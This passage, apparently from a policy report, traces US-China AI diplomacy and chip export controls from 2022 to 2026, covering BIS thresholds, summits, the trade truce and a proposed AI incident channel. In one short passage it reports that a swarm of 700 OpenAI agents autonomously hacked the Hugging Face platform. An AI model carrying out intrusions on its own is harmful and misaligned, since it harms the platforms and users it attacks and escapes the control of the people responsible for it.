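These are sensible tests of whether a control is worth trying. But none of them limits how much a control can harm the other country's civilian economy, so a control on a chip with thousands of peaceful uses could pass all four.

Sullivan also hoped that restraint would discourage retaliation. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he explained that the small yard was partly a signal that Washington could go further and had chosen not to, so Beijing should be careful how sharply it hit back. This introduced some linkage, since future American controls would depend partly on Chinese conduct, but it kept the bargaining within economic policy. The AI talks could survive as long as Beijing answered chip controls with economic measures and left the talks alone.

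### Four rounds of chip controls

The most important technologies in the "small yard" were chips for training AI models and the machines that make those chips. BIS, the US export control agency, issued four main sets of rules on both under Biden.

| Date | What the rules added | Main threshold | Where they applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | AI chips; equipment and American help for advanced chip factories | Processing score of 4,800 together with a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second | China |
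| 17 October 2023 | Chips with slower links; smaller chips that buyers could combine | Score of 4,800 at any link speed, or 1,600 for densely built chips | China, more than 40 other countries, and companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate |
| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; 24 more types of chipmaking equipment; 140 named companies and organisations | Memory speed of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre | Mainly China |
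| 13 January 2025 | AI chips everywhere; the most capable closed AI models | Score of 4,800 for chips; 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training for models | The whole world, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners |

The processing score is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100, made by the American company Nvidia, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. It can also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. It was therefore over both limits in the 2022 rules. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processor but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and Chinese companies could buy it legally.

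The 2022 rules also required American companies to get a licence before supplying equipment to Chinese factories that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or later, or comparably advanced memory. American citizens needed a licence to help those factories.

BIS closed the A800 gap a year later by dropping the test for link speed. It also expected buyers to combine several small chips in place of one large one, so it added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips scoring 1,600 or more now needed a licence if their density was at least 5.92. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 148 × 16, or 2,368, with a density of about 2.9. That score was just below 2,400, where lighter restrictions began for chips of that density.

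The H20 had a slow processor but a lot of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. This made it good at running trained models. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of this memory as a separate product, with a limit that every type in production exceeded. The aim was to make it harder for Chinese companies to build comparable chips.

The January 2025 rules, issued a week before Biden left office, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Most countries outside the group of 18 each received an allowance, lasting until the end of 2027, of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent (a total processing score of 790 million). BIS also controlled AI models themselves for the first time, by restricting exports of the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the most capable closed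 models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rules, before companies had to comply with most of them.

BIS had to take these steps to make the original controls work, because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the limits and buyers could get restricted chips through other countries. But each step brought in more products and more countries. In little more than two years, controls that had begun with sales to one country became a worldwide licensing system.

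### As large a lead as possible

Sullivan's aim had sounded much less modest three weeks before the first chip rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), he said that Washington used to follow a "sliding scale" and was content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips.

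The change had a large effect even when BIS left its thresholds alone. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as technology improves, so the competitor can buy what was advanced a few years ago. The limit of 4,800 did not rise. In 2022 Nvidia's newest chip, the H100, scored about three times the limit. The B200, which Nvidia announced in March 2024, scored about 36,000, or seven and a half times the limit. The gap between what American and Chinese companies could buy had more than doubled. Sullivan was right to say in his January 2024 talk that the standards behind the controls were constant, and the lead grew because they were.

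When The Wire China asked Sullivan how this aim fitted with a small yard, he replied that the controls covered a small number of chips, and that a significant lead in computing power would help the United States stay ahead in AI. The answer is consistent, because "small" describes the number of products controlled and "as large as possible" describes the lead Washington wants in those products. Nobody would see a problem with this approach for a coating that hides aircraft from radar, because hardly anything in civilian life depends on it.

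AI chips are different because so many civilian industries may come to depend on them. Sullivan acknowledged this on The Cognitive Revolution, when the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the United States was trying to deny Chinese people AI doctors. Sullivan said it was not, and doubted that the controls would have that effect. But he also said that China's technology companies had close ties to its military, so Washington could not sell them chips for one purpose and withhold chips for another. He added that generative AI had made officials think differently about "what exactly is inside the yard".

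Some Americans thought the yard was too small. Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, argued in a collection of responses published by Brookings that the two economies needed to decouple. Biden's policy was restrained by comparison and left most trade unaffected. The claim that the policy was narrow is much weaker for AI. The controls targeted the input Chinese developers most needed and could not easily make themselves, and were meant to keep those developers as far behind as possible.

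### China's objections and its mineral controls

In March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, told reporters that American talk of guardrails really meant that China should not respond when attacked. If Washington kept speeding down the wrong road, he said, "no amount of guardrails" would prevent a crash. On this view, guardrails enable containment, because a lower risk of war lets the United States press China harder. Some Chinese analysts made the same complaint about naval crisis lines.

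Washington issued the second set of chip rules four weeks before Biden met Xi in California, which gave Qin's argument some support. Sullivan's 2022 speech gave it more support, because he had praised the controls on Russia for showing that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries", a much wider purpose than keeping a few weapons technologies out of China's hands.

The guardrails did not stop China from responding. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips, radar and fibre-optic equipment. On 20 October 2023, three days after the second set of chip rules, it announced similar controls on graphite, which is used in batteries. On 3 December 2024, the day after the third set, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Sullivan later called the gallium and germanium restrictions "quite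 manageable" and credited the small yard for China's caution. China may also have held back because it was still building its own export control system, or because it needed customers.

Xi's objection was more basic. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, Xi told him that the two countries first had to settle whether they were "rivals or partners". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Rejects US Theory of Great Power Competition* takes this to mean that Xi, like Wang, thought they could not be both. This is hard to defend as a general claim. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on eradicating smallpox while remaining rivals throughout, and China was selling the United States hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year while calling American policy containment.

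The objection is more persuasive for AI alone. Washington was asking Beijing to help make AI safe while trying to stop Chinese companies from building the best AI. A government that is behind has good reason to be wary of limits, which could lock in its rival's lead. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Chinese officials "naturally" saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, urged the American side to have "clear-eyed expectations". According to the article, Beijing had a history of saying it was behind to win easier terms, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Each side therefore had reason to fear that an agreement would help the other more.

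Sullivan thought China's case contradicted itself. He told Labenz that the people who compare the chip controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor also tend to say that the controls don't work. But a policy can be meant to hold a country back and still fail, or it can work for a few years until the country builds its own chip industry, which Labenz thought likely. Beijing would have reason to resent the controls in either case.

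### Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They agreed to restore military and anti-drug contacts and to begin official talks on AI. Two weeks earlier, both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and Wang seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency hotline for AI. Sullivan believed they were sincere, but that they were less worried than the Americans and expected the work to take a long time. In January 2024 he and Wang met in Bangkok and settled the main points of the new dialogue, which was to begin that spring.

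### Geneva

The closed-door talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Associated Press' *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024) described their purpose as laying out each country's approach to the promise and dangers of AI. The same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and solar cells. The Chinese delegation stayed, which was a small success for keeping the AI talks separate from the trade dispute.

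American officials had told reporters before the meeting that export controls were not up for negotiation. But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. In its public summary of the meeting, Beijing also objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, while Washington used its summary to complain about China's misuse of the technology. Neither government announced an agreement.

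One explanation is that the two delegations were mismatched. MacCarthy and Schonander write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Singer gives a similar account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. He adds that the Chinese officials wanted the export controls lifted, so the two sides had come expecting different conversations.

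The difference in staffing was probably more a symptom of this disagreement than its cause. According to China's announcement, its delegation, led by the diplomat Yang Tao, included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. They could have discussed technical risks if Beijing had wanted them to. The Chinese side also raised technology restrictions at higher levels. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), given in Beijing that August, Sullivan said that he had explained the small yard to his hosts and that the two sides had not reached agreement. Better-matched delegations might have made the day in Geneva more useful, but they could not have resolved the disagreement over the purpose of the talks.

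It is less clear why the Chinese officials played down the danger of losing control of AI. Sullivan thought they were sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing was more interested in applying AI across its economy than in racing to build systems that could match people at any intellectual task, so extreme risks seemed abstract. Remler doubted this. He said that Chinese researchers followed American work closely, and that the heads of China's leading AI laboratories complained openly about their shortage of computing power. If he is right, China was behind because it lacked chips, and its diplomats had an obvious motive for talking about chips first. Both men may be partly right, because the foreign ministry need not have the same worries or ambitions as engineers who want to build the most powerful models.

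The obvious trade was for Washington to relax its chip controls and Beijing to promise stronger safety measures. Singer notes that the United States rejected "chips for safety" in 2024, and he thinks it should keep doing so. Relaxing the controls was like the extra demand in the 1970s bargaining example, a concession so large that it made the package worse than no deal. Washington believed the chips would strengthen China's military, and it had no way to check whether Beijing was keeping its safety promises. Beijing was unlikely to value a conversation about risk enough to offer much in return.

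In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan concedes that the Geneva talks "didn't produce any significant results". He says the two sides did identify critical areas of risk that needed more work, but he does not list these areas.

### Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

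Sullivan writes that the sentence about nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly any reasonable person would disagree with it. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so accepting it would also separate China from a close partner. Sullivan agreed with The Wire China's description of the statement as obvious, calling it the "lowest of low hanging fruit", but he valued it as the first time American and Chinese leaders had jointly addressed a specific danger from AI.

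The presidents' statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is narrower than some descriptions of it, such as the Los Angeles Times's report that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A government could follow the statement and still let AI analyse radar warnings, choose targets or recommend a launch to a leader with five minutes to decide. The statement did not define human control or provide any way to verify it.

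The promise did not require either country to change its plans, as far as anyone outside knows. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human involved in such decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had its own reasons for the policy and would have kept to it whatever the other did, so the diplomats were negotiating over when and where to announce it. Their argument is compatible with Sullivan's account, because if the year of bargaining was about Russia and Chinese suspicion, the difficulty was not over the content of the promise.

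Lima is still useful evidence that AI can be kept separate from other disputes. Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July over arms sales to Taiwan, yet four months later Xi agreed to a statement on AI and nuclear weapons without getting any concession on chips. Washington issued its third set of chip rules about two weeks afterwards.

### Why no second round followed

For a while both governments said they wanted to meet again. During Sullivan's visit in August 2024, he and Wang agreed to hold another round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, but they did not announce a date. In September Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador in Beijing, said the conversation was at "a very early stage" and that he hoped China would be ready for a serious discussion of military AI, as Cookson reported for the Atlantic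 Council. His remark suggests that Beijing had not yet agreed to such a discussion and that the Geneva talks had not covered military AI in depth, although MacCarthy and Schonander describe those talks as focused on military uses.

No public record shows that either side called off the talks. China had announced its suspension of the nuclear talks and given a reason, but it announced nothing similar about AI. Most likely, neither government tried very hard to continue them in the autumn of 2024. Beijing had learned that Washington would not discuss chips, and it saw AI risk as a long-term subject. With a US election in November, Chinese officials also had little reason to begin a series of meetings with people who might soon be out of office. This explanation is partly guesswork, because most of the detailed accounts come from Americans.

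The cause of the longer gap is clearer. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had advised Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue, but that the new administration preferred to leave AI alone and "didn't seem particularly interested". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Geneva was still the only official round as of May 2026. As with climate, a change of president in Washington interrupted the work for much longer than any quarrel with Beijing had.

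### What the doctrines achieved

On the five-level scale of cooperation, the Geneva meeting was a single instance of the first level, talks. The Lima statement looks like the fourth, a matching commitment without inspection, though an unusually easy one. The two governments achieved nothing on AI at the levels in between. They discussed an emergency line at Woodside but did not set one up, and none of the participants describes an exchange of testing methods in Geneva. An emergency line needs staff, equipment and agreement about what counts as an emergency, while the Lima statement needed only two leaders willing to say something they already believed, even though a presidential commitment seems more ambitious.

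The doctrines did more to protect diplomacy in general. Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the first chip rules and at Woodside four weeks after the second. China complained about the rules and restricted mineral exports, but it still attended the meetings. This is good evidence that the two countries can hold talks, including talks on AI, without a truce over chips. The guardrails worked less well in political or military disputes, as China had shown when it refused the call about the balloon.

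A détente probably would not have rescued the Geneva talks. They took place during one of the calmest periods in US-China relations under Biden, when military contacts were resuming and the two presidents had recently met. Beijing wanted access to chips, and friendlier relations would not have satisfied it without that access. Singer argues that a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI competition is "neither realistic nor desirable". Even a supporter of such a bargain has to explain why Washington would sell China the chips while it still believed that a lead in AI was a military advantage.

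## The trade truce and the return of AI talks, 2025–2026

After Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese officials held no further AI talks until September 2026. In between, the two countries fought a trade war severe enough to stop much of their commerce, then agreed a truce in October 2025. The truce alone did not revive the AI talks, which resumed after the American company Anthropic built a model that was alarmingly good at hacking. The presidents were still discussing AI in November 2026 as Washington tightened its chip controls. So far, the two countries have achieved little beyond a dialogue, an unfinished warning channel and some spoken assurances.

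### Tariffs against rare earths

Trump put a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and doubled it in March, citing China's part in the fentanyl trade. In April he added far larger tariffs, and China retaliated with its own. By the middle of the month, the new American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent, and China's new tariffs on American goods had reached 125 per cent.

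China could also apply pressure more selectively, by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and disk drives. It mines most of the world's supply and refines an even larger share. On 4 April it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and within weeks some car factories had to stop production. In Geneva in May, negotiators cut the new American tariffs to 30 per cent and the Chinese ones to 10 per cent for 90 days, but the metals remained scarce. Washington then restricted exports of chip-design software to China, and lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to speed up the licences.

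The two governments repeated this exchange on a larger scale in the autumn. On 29 September BIS extended its export blacklist to any company at least half-owned by a blacklisted one, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend most of these measures until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended the blacklist extension and halved its fentanyl tariff, while China suspended its October controls and resumed buying American soybeans.

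Biden's officials had refused to bargain over export controls. Trump's officials had now traded two of them for minerals, so Beijing had reason to think that others might be negotiable. But both sides kept the bargaining within economic policy and did not tie it to AI safety.

### From Busan to Beijing

In South Korea, China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation. According to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), the presidents did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed. Trade negotiators continued to meet, including in Paris in March 2026, so the two governments had a forum where they could have taken up the subject. Relations were calmer and Beijing had shown interest, but Washington seems not to have been interested.

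On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks to warn them about the model.

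Mythos gave both governments reasons to talk, though probably different ones. Beijing faced an American model that might break into Chinese networks, and Chinese companies could not use it to test their own defences. Washington had the lead but could not expect to keep it for long. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes China as only slightly behind at the cutting edge. A Chinese developer with a similar model might publish it for anyone to download.

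Trump travelled to Beijing in May. Chow reports that the two countries agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, but Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that the leaders signed nothing on AI. Most likely the presidents agreed in principle and left the date and agenda to their officials, who met four months later.

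A second scare came in July, when a swarm of 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Mythos had shown what a model could do for a human attacker, but this attack had no human behind it, and the company responsible was American.

### New York and Washington

The two governments were quarrelling about AI as Xi prepared to visit Washington. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. Eight days later Bessent said the United States was open to discussing AI risks the two countries share (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks"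 with China, Bessent says*).

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) describes trade and AI as the meeting's joint focus. Bessent announced afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he told CNBC he wanted agreed protocols for runaway agents and for criminals or other non-state actors online. Asked about Hugging Face, he blamed OpenAI's management and said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

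China's commerce ministry called this meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although their diplomats and technology officials had held a separate meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. The ministry also said the dialogue took place within the economic and trade consultation mechanism, at its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI was now handled by the officials negotiating tariffs, who met regularly and had the presidents' attention. This made the AI talks easier to start but also exposed them to trade disputes. If the truce collapsed and the trade negotiators stopped meeting, the AI talks would lose their venue, even if neither government had intended to link the two.

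On 24 September, Trump publicly wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the White House that day, Xi urged him to accept safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Roytburg pointed out that American officials were discussing the guardrails Trump publicly rejected (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

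The confusion continued after the summit. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel. Trump had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His remark is easier to reconcile with the fact sheet if he meant limits on American companies, since neither the dialogue nor the channel imposes any.

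The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to continue the truce until 10 January 2027. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel lacks

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that in mid-November officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen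 after an alert. Neither government has announced that the channel is working or has been tested.

Whether the channel would help depends on these details. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into the network of a Chinese power company, OpenAI would probably be the first to know whose agents they were. It would have to tell the American office that runs the channel, and that office would have to reach a Chinese official with the authority to warn the power company and assure the army that the break-in was not an attack. Each step would take time, and the first depends on a private company admitting a serious mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan had left out the private sector.

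The threshold for an alert is also hard to set. A low threshold would have each government sending many alerts, each revealing something about its own companies' weaknesses. A high threshold would exclude the early, ambiguous stage of an incident, when a warning is most useful.

Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought the two sides would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. He said they did not have to establish strategic trust first, only admit that they were both vulnerable. Chinese military writers have usually put trust before contact, so his view is encouraging, but he does not speak for the government.

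In a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri points out that even a perfect channel would operate only after something had gone wrong. He argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods partly addressed this, since it covered the evaluation of models before release, but it did not require anyone to run tests.

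### Chips permitted, refused and restricted

Meanwhile, Washington tightened its chip controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below Biden's limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

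The H200 has a processing score of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times Biden's limit. In January 2026 BIS wrote the change into its rules, agreeing to consider applications case by case for chips scoring under 21,000. This covered the H200 but not the newer and much faster B200. The change moved US policy away from Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead and back toward the old sliding scale.

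China showed little interest in buying. Its regulators had questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20 in July 2025 and discouraged companies from ordering it. Stan reported that sales of the chips Washington had licensed were still stalled in September 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Beijing no longer wants to depend on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He says Chinese leaders would rather support domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei, and accept weaker chips for a while.

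If MacCarthy is right, Beijing too had lost much of its interest in trading progress on safety for access to chips, the bargain Chinese officials seemed to want in Geneva. That would help to explain why AI talks could begin without it. But Chinese companies still wanted the computing power, and many rented it from data centres outside China that could buy Nvidia's chips legally. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The November rule is therefore a tougher test of the AI talks than a ban on chips that Beijing was already discouraging companies from buying.

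| Date | Diplomacy | Chips and other export controls |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tariffs reach 145 and 125 per cent | Washington stops H20 sales; China licenses seven rare earths |
| July–August 2025 | Tariffs reduced while talks continue | Washington allows H20 sales again |
| October 2025 | Busan truce; China raises AI | Both sides suspend their newest controls |
| December 2025–January 2026 | No AI talks | Washington allows H200 sales |
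| May 2026 | Beijing summit; AI talks agreed in principle | H200 policy unchanged |
| September 2026 | First AI dialogue since 2024; incident channel agreed | Licensed chips still not reaching China |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen summit discusses AI | Washington restricts remote access to chips |

Washington loosened its controls in the winter of 2025–26, but AI talks did not follow. When it tightened them in November, it did not visibly lose any talks. Beijing complained about the inconsistency. A China Daily editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. But the editorial also called for more dialogue on AI, which its headline described as helping to manage risks.

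### The Nvidia affair

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce. The United States halved its fentanyl-related tariff on Chinese goods to 10% and suspended for a year a rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended for a year the rare-earth export controls it had announced earlier that month. On 8 December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

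The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had come just before the planned AI safety talks, "extinguishing already faint hopes for cooperation". MacCarthy replied the next day. He agreed that relations would suffer and expected tighter chip controls, and perhaps a new attempt to ban Chinese models in the United States. But he did not think the affair would end the dialogue. Bessent had promoted the talks in his speech of 10 November, after the story broke, without mentioning Huang. MacCarthy also cited a new report that assesses AI risks in terms familiar to Western researchers. It came from a committee of the World Internet Conference, a body tied to China's internet regulator, and he took it as a sign that Beijing was ready to discuss hacking, biological weapons and loss of control as well as the regulation of online content.

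MacCarthy's prediction about chips came true quickly. The remote access rule took effect within a week. On 24 November Caixin ran headlines reporting that Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, and also that Trump had congratulated Huang on his "return". Several further measures were before Congress, most of them attached to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
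- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, to prevent smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.
- The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House has passed, would strengthen the Commerce Department's authority over rented chips.

House leaders of both parties seemed receptive to stricter controls on AI chip exports. Congress was still weighing the controls on 3 December, when The Washington Sun published *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A law imposing them would last longer than a BIS rule and would limit what a president could offer Beijing, just as the Jackson–Vanik amendment constrained Nixon and Ford. That amendment concerned normal trade status, and in November one senator proposed a bill to revoke China's.

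### Shenzhen and the missing session

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the most ambitious description of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Trump spoke of a strong shared interest in super intelligence but did not go into definitions, and the report does not explain what a minimum guardrail would be. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It also fits poorly with Trump's opposition to global AI rules, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It would be unwise to read much into "minimum guardrails" until one of the governments sets out specific ones in writing.

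Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or merely that someone set the rules beforehand. In Xinhua's account, Xi said only that AI must remain under human control and did not mention the armed forces. For now the agreement is known only from Bessent's description of the conversation, but if the two governments published the same text, it would count as a matching commitment without inspection, the fourth of the five levels of cooperation.

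It is not clear whether the dialogue's November session took place. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the United States had promised it "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". MacCarthy expected technical discussions before the presidents met. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) mentions such a session. On 24 November, Abiri's commentary still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have published a date, a list of participants or an outcome, although both issued summaries after the Geneva talks in 2024.

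Officials may have met quietly on the sidelines of the summit. If they did not, the chip rule or the Huang affair may have been why, or the meeting may simply have been delayed, since the two sides also put off a decision on extending the trade truce. This uncertainty weakens the claim that the talks survived the new controls. The presidents discussed AI on the day the rule took effect, and Bessent was still speaking warmly of the subject a day later, but it is unclear whether the specialists are still talking.

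### Truce, fear or the summit calendar?

*Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, calls the state of relations that month a "fragile US-China detente". There was some evidence of a detente. Xi said that cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud was producing results, and Beijing had suspended its work with Washington on the first two in 2022. The two sides had set up boards for trade and investment, and agreed in Shenzhen to draw up a plan for what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". But they had extended the truce by only two months. Chinese shipments of rare earths were far below their level before the trade war escalated, and China had delivered only a fraction of its promised farm purchases other than soybeans. Much of the easing also depended on Trump and Xi personally. Ng reported that Trump told Xi there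 would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

The truce had been in force for more than six months before the presidents agreed on any AI talks, so even if it counts as a détente, it was not enough to produce them. It is harder to say whether the truce was necessary, because every AI meeting of 2026 took place while it held, and there is no period without a truce to compare.

The sequence of events seems to favor the Mythos explanation, but the timing of the talks may simply reflect the timing of summits. China raised AI at Busan, before Mythos, without result, and the presidents took the subject up in Beijing, after Mythos. Trade relations had not changed much between the two meetings, but American officials had become more worried about what AI could do. However, Beijing was also the presidents' first meeting since Busan. Trump had originally planned to be there at the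 beginning of April, about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, but he postponed the trip because of the war with Iran. A summit on the original date would have shown whether the talks could restart without Mythos.

Fear of AI cannot explain the truce, which came five months before Mythos. A kind of parity may explain it, since each government had found in 2025 that it could seriously damage the other's industries and that the other could retaliate. The third-cause theory, in which a single shared fear or balance of power produces both the easing and the cooperation, therefore doesn't fit 2026 well. The truce and the AI talks seem to have had different causes, though the truce gave Bessent and He a reason to meet.

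The order of events also counts against the idea that AI cooperation leads to détente. The easing came before the AI talks, and nothing since suggests that the talks have softened either side's position on chips. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step". Holding something back gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher. If Beijing treats the AI talks the same way, they will move slowly even if the presidents get on well.

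Trump had kept a large arms sale to Taiwan on hold, so the AI talks have not yet faced a crisis over the island, the kind of event that has most often led Beijing to cut contact. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. If the truce lapses and the two sides still answer each other's AI alerts, that will be stronger evidence that AI cooperation does not require détente than anything that happened in 2026.

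## Taiwanese chipmaking and the Taiwan question, 2020–2026

Taiwan could disrupt any agreement between Washington and Beijing, but it matters more to agreements on AI than to most others because nearly all the chips that run frontier models pass through factories there. New plants in Arizona have started to change this, although in the summer of 2026 every advanced Nvidia processor from Arizona still had to be shipped to Taiwan before anyone could use it. A deal to limit computing power would therefore rely on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and the United States supplies with weapons.

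### Who makes an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips but do not manufacture them. They send the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Packaging then joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of memory.

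| Stage | Main companies | Where it happened in 2026 | Next step outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Already outside Taiwan |
| Processor dies | TSMC | Mainly Taiwan; some in Arizona | More advanced dies from Arizona in late 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Packaging in Indiana in late 2028 |
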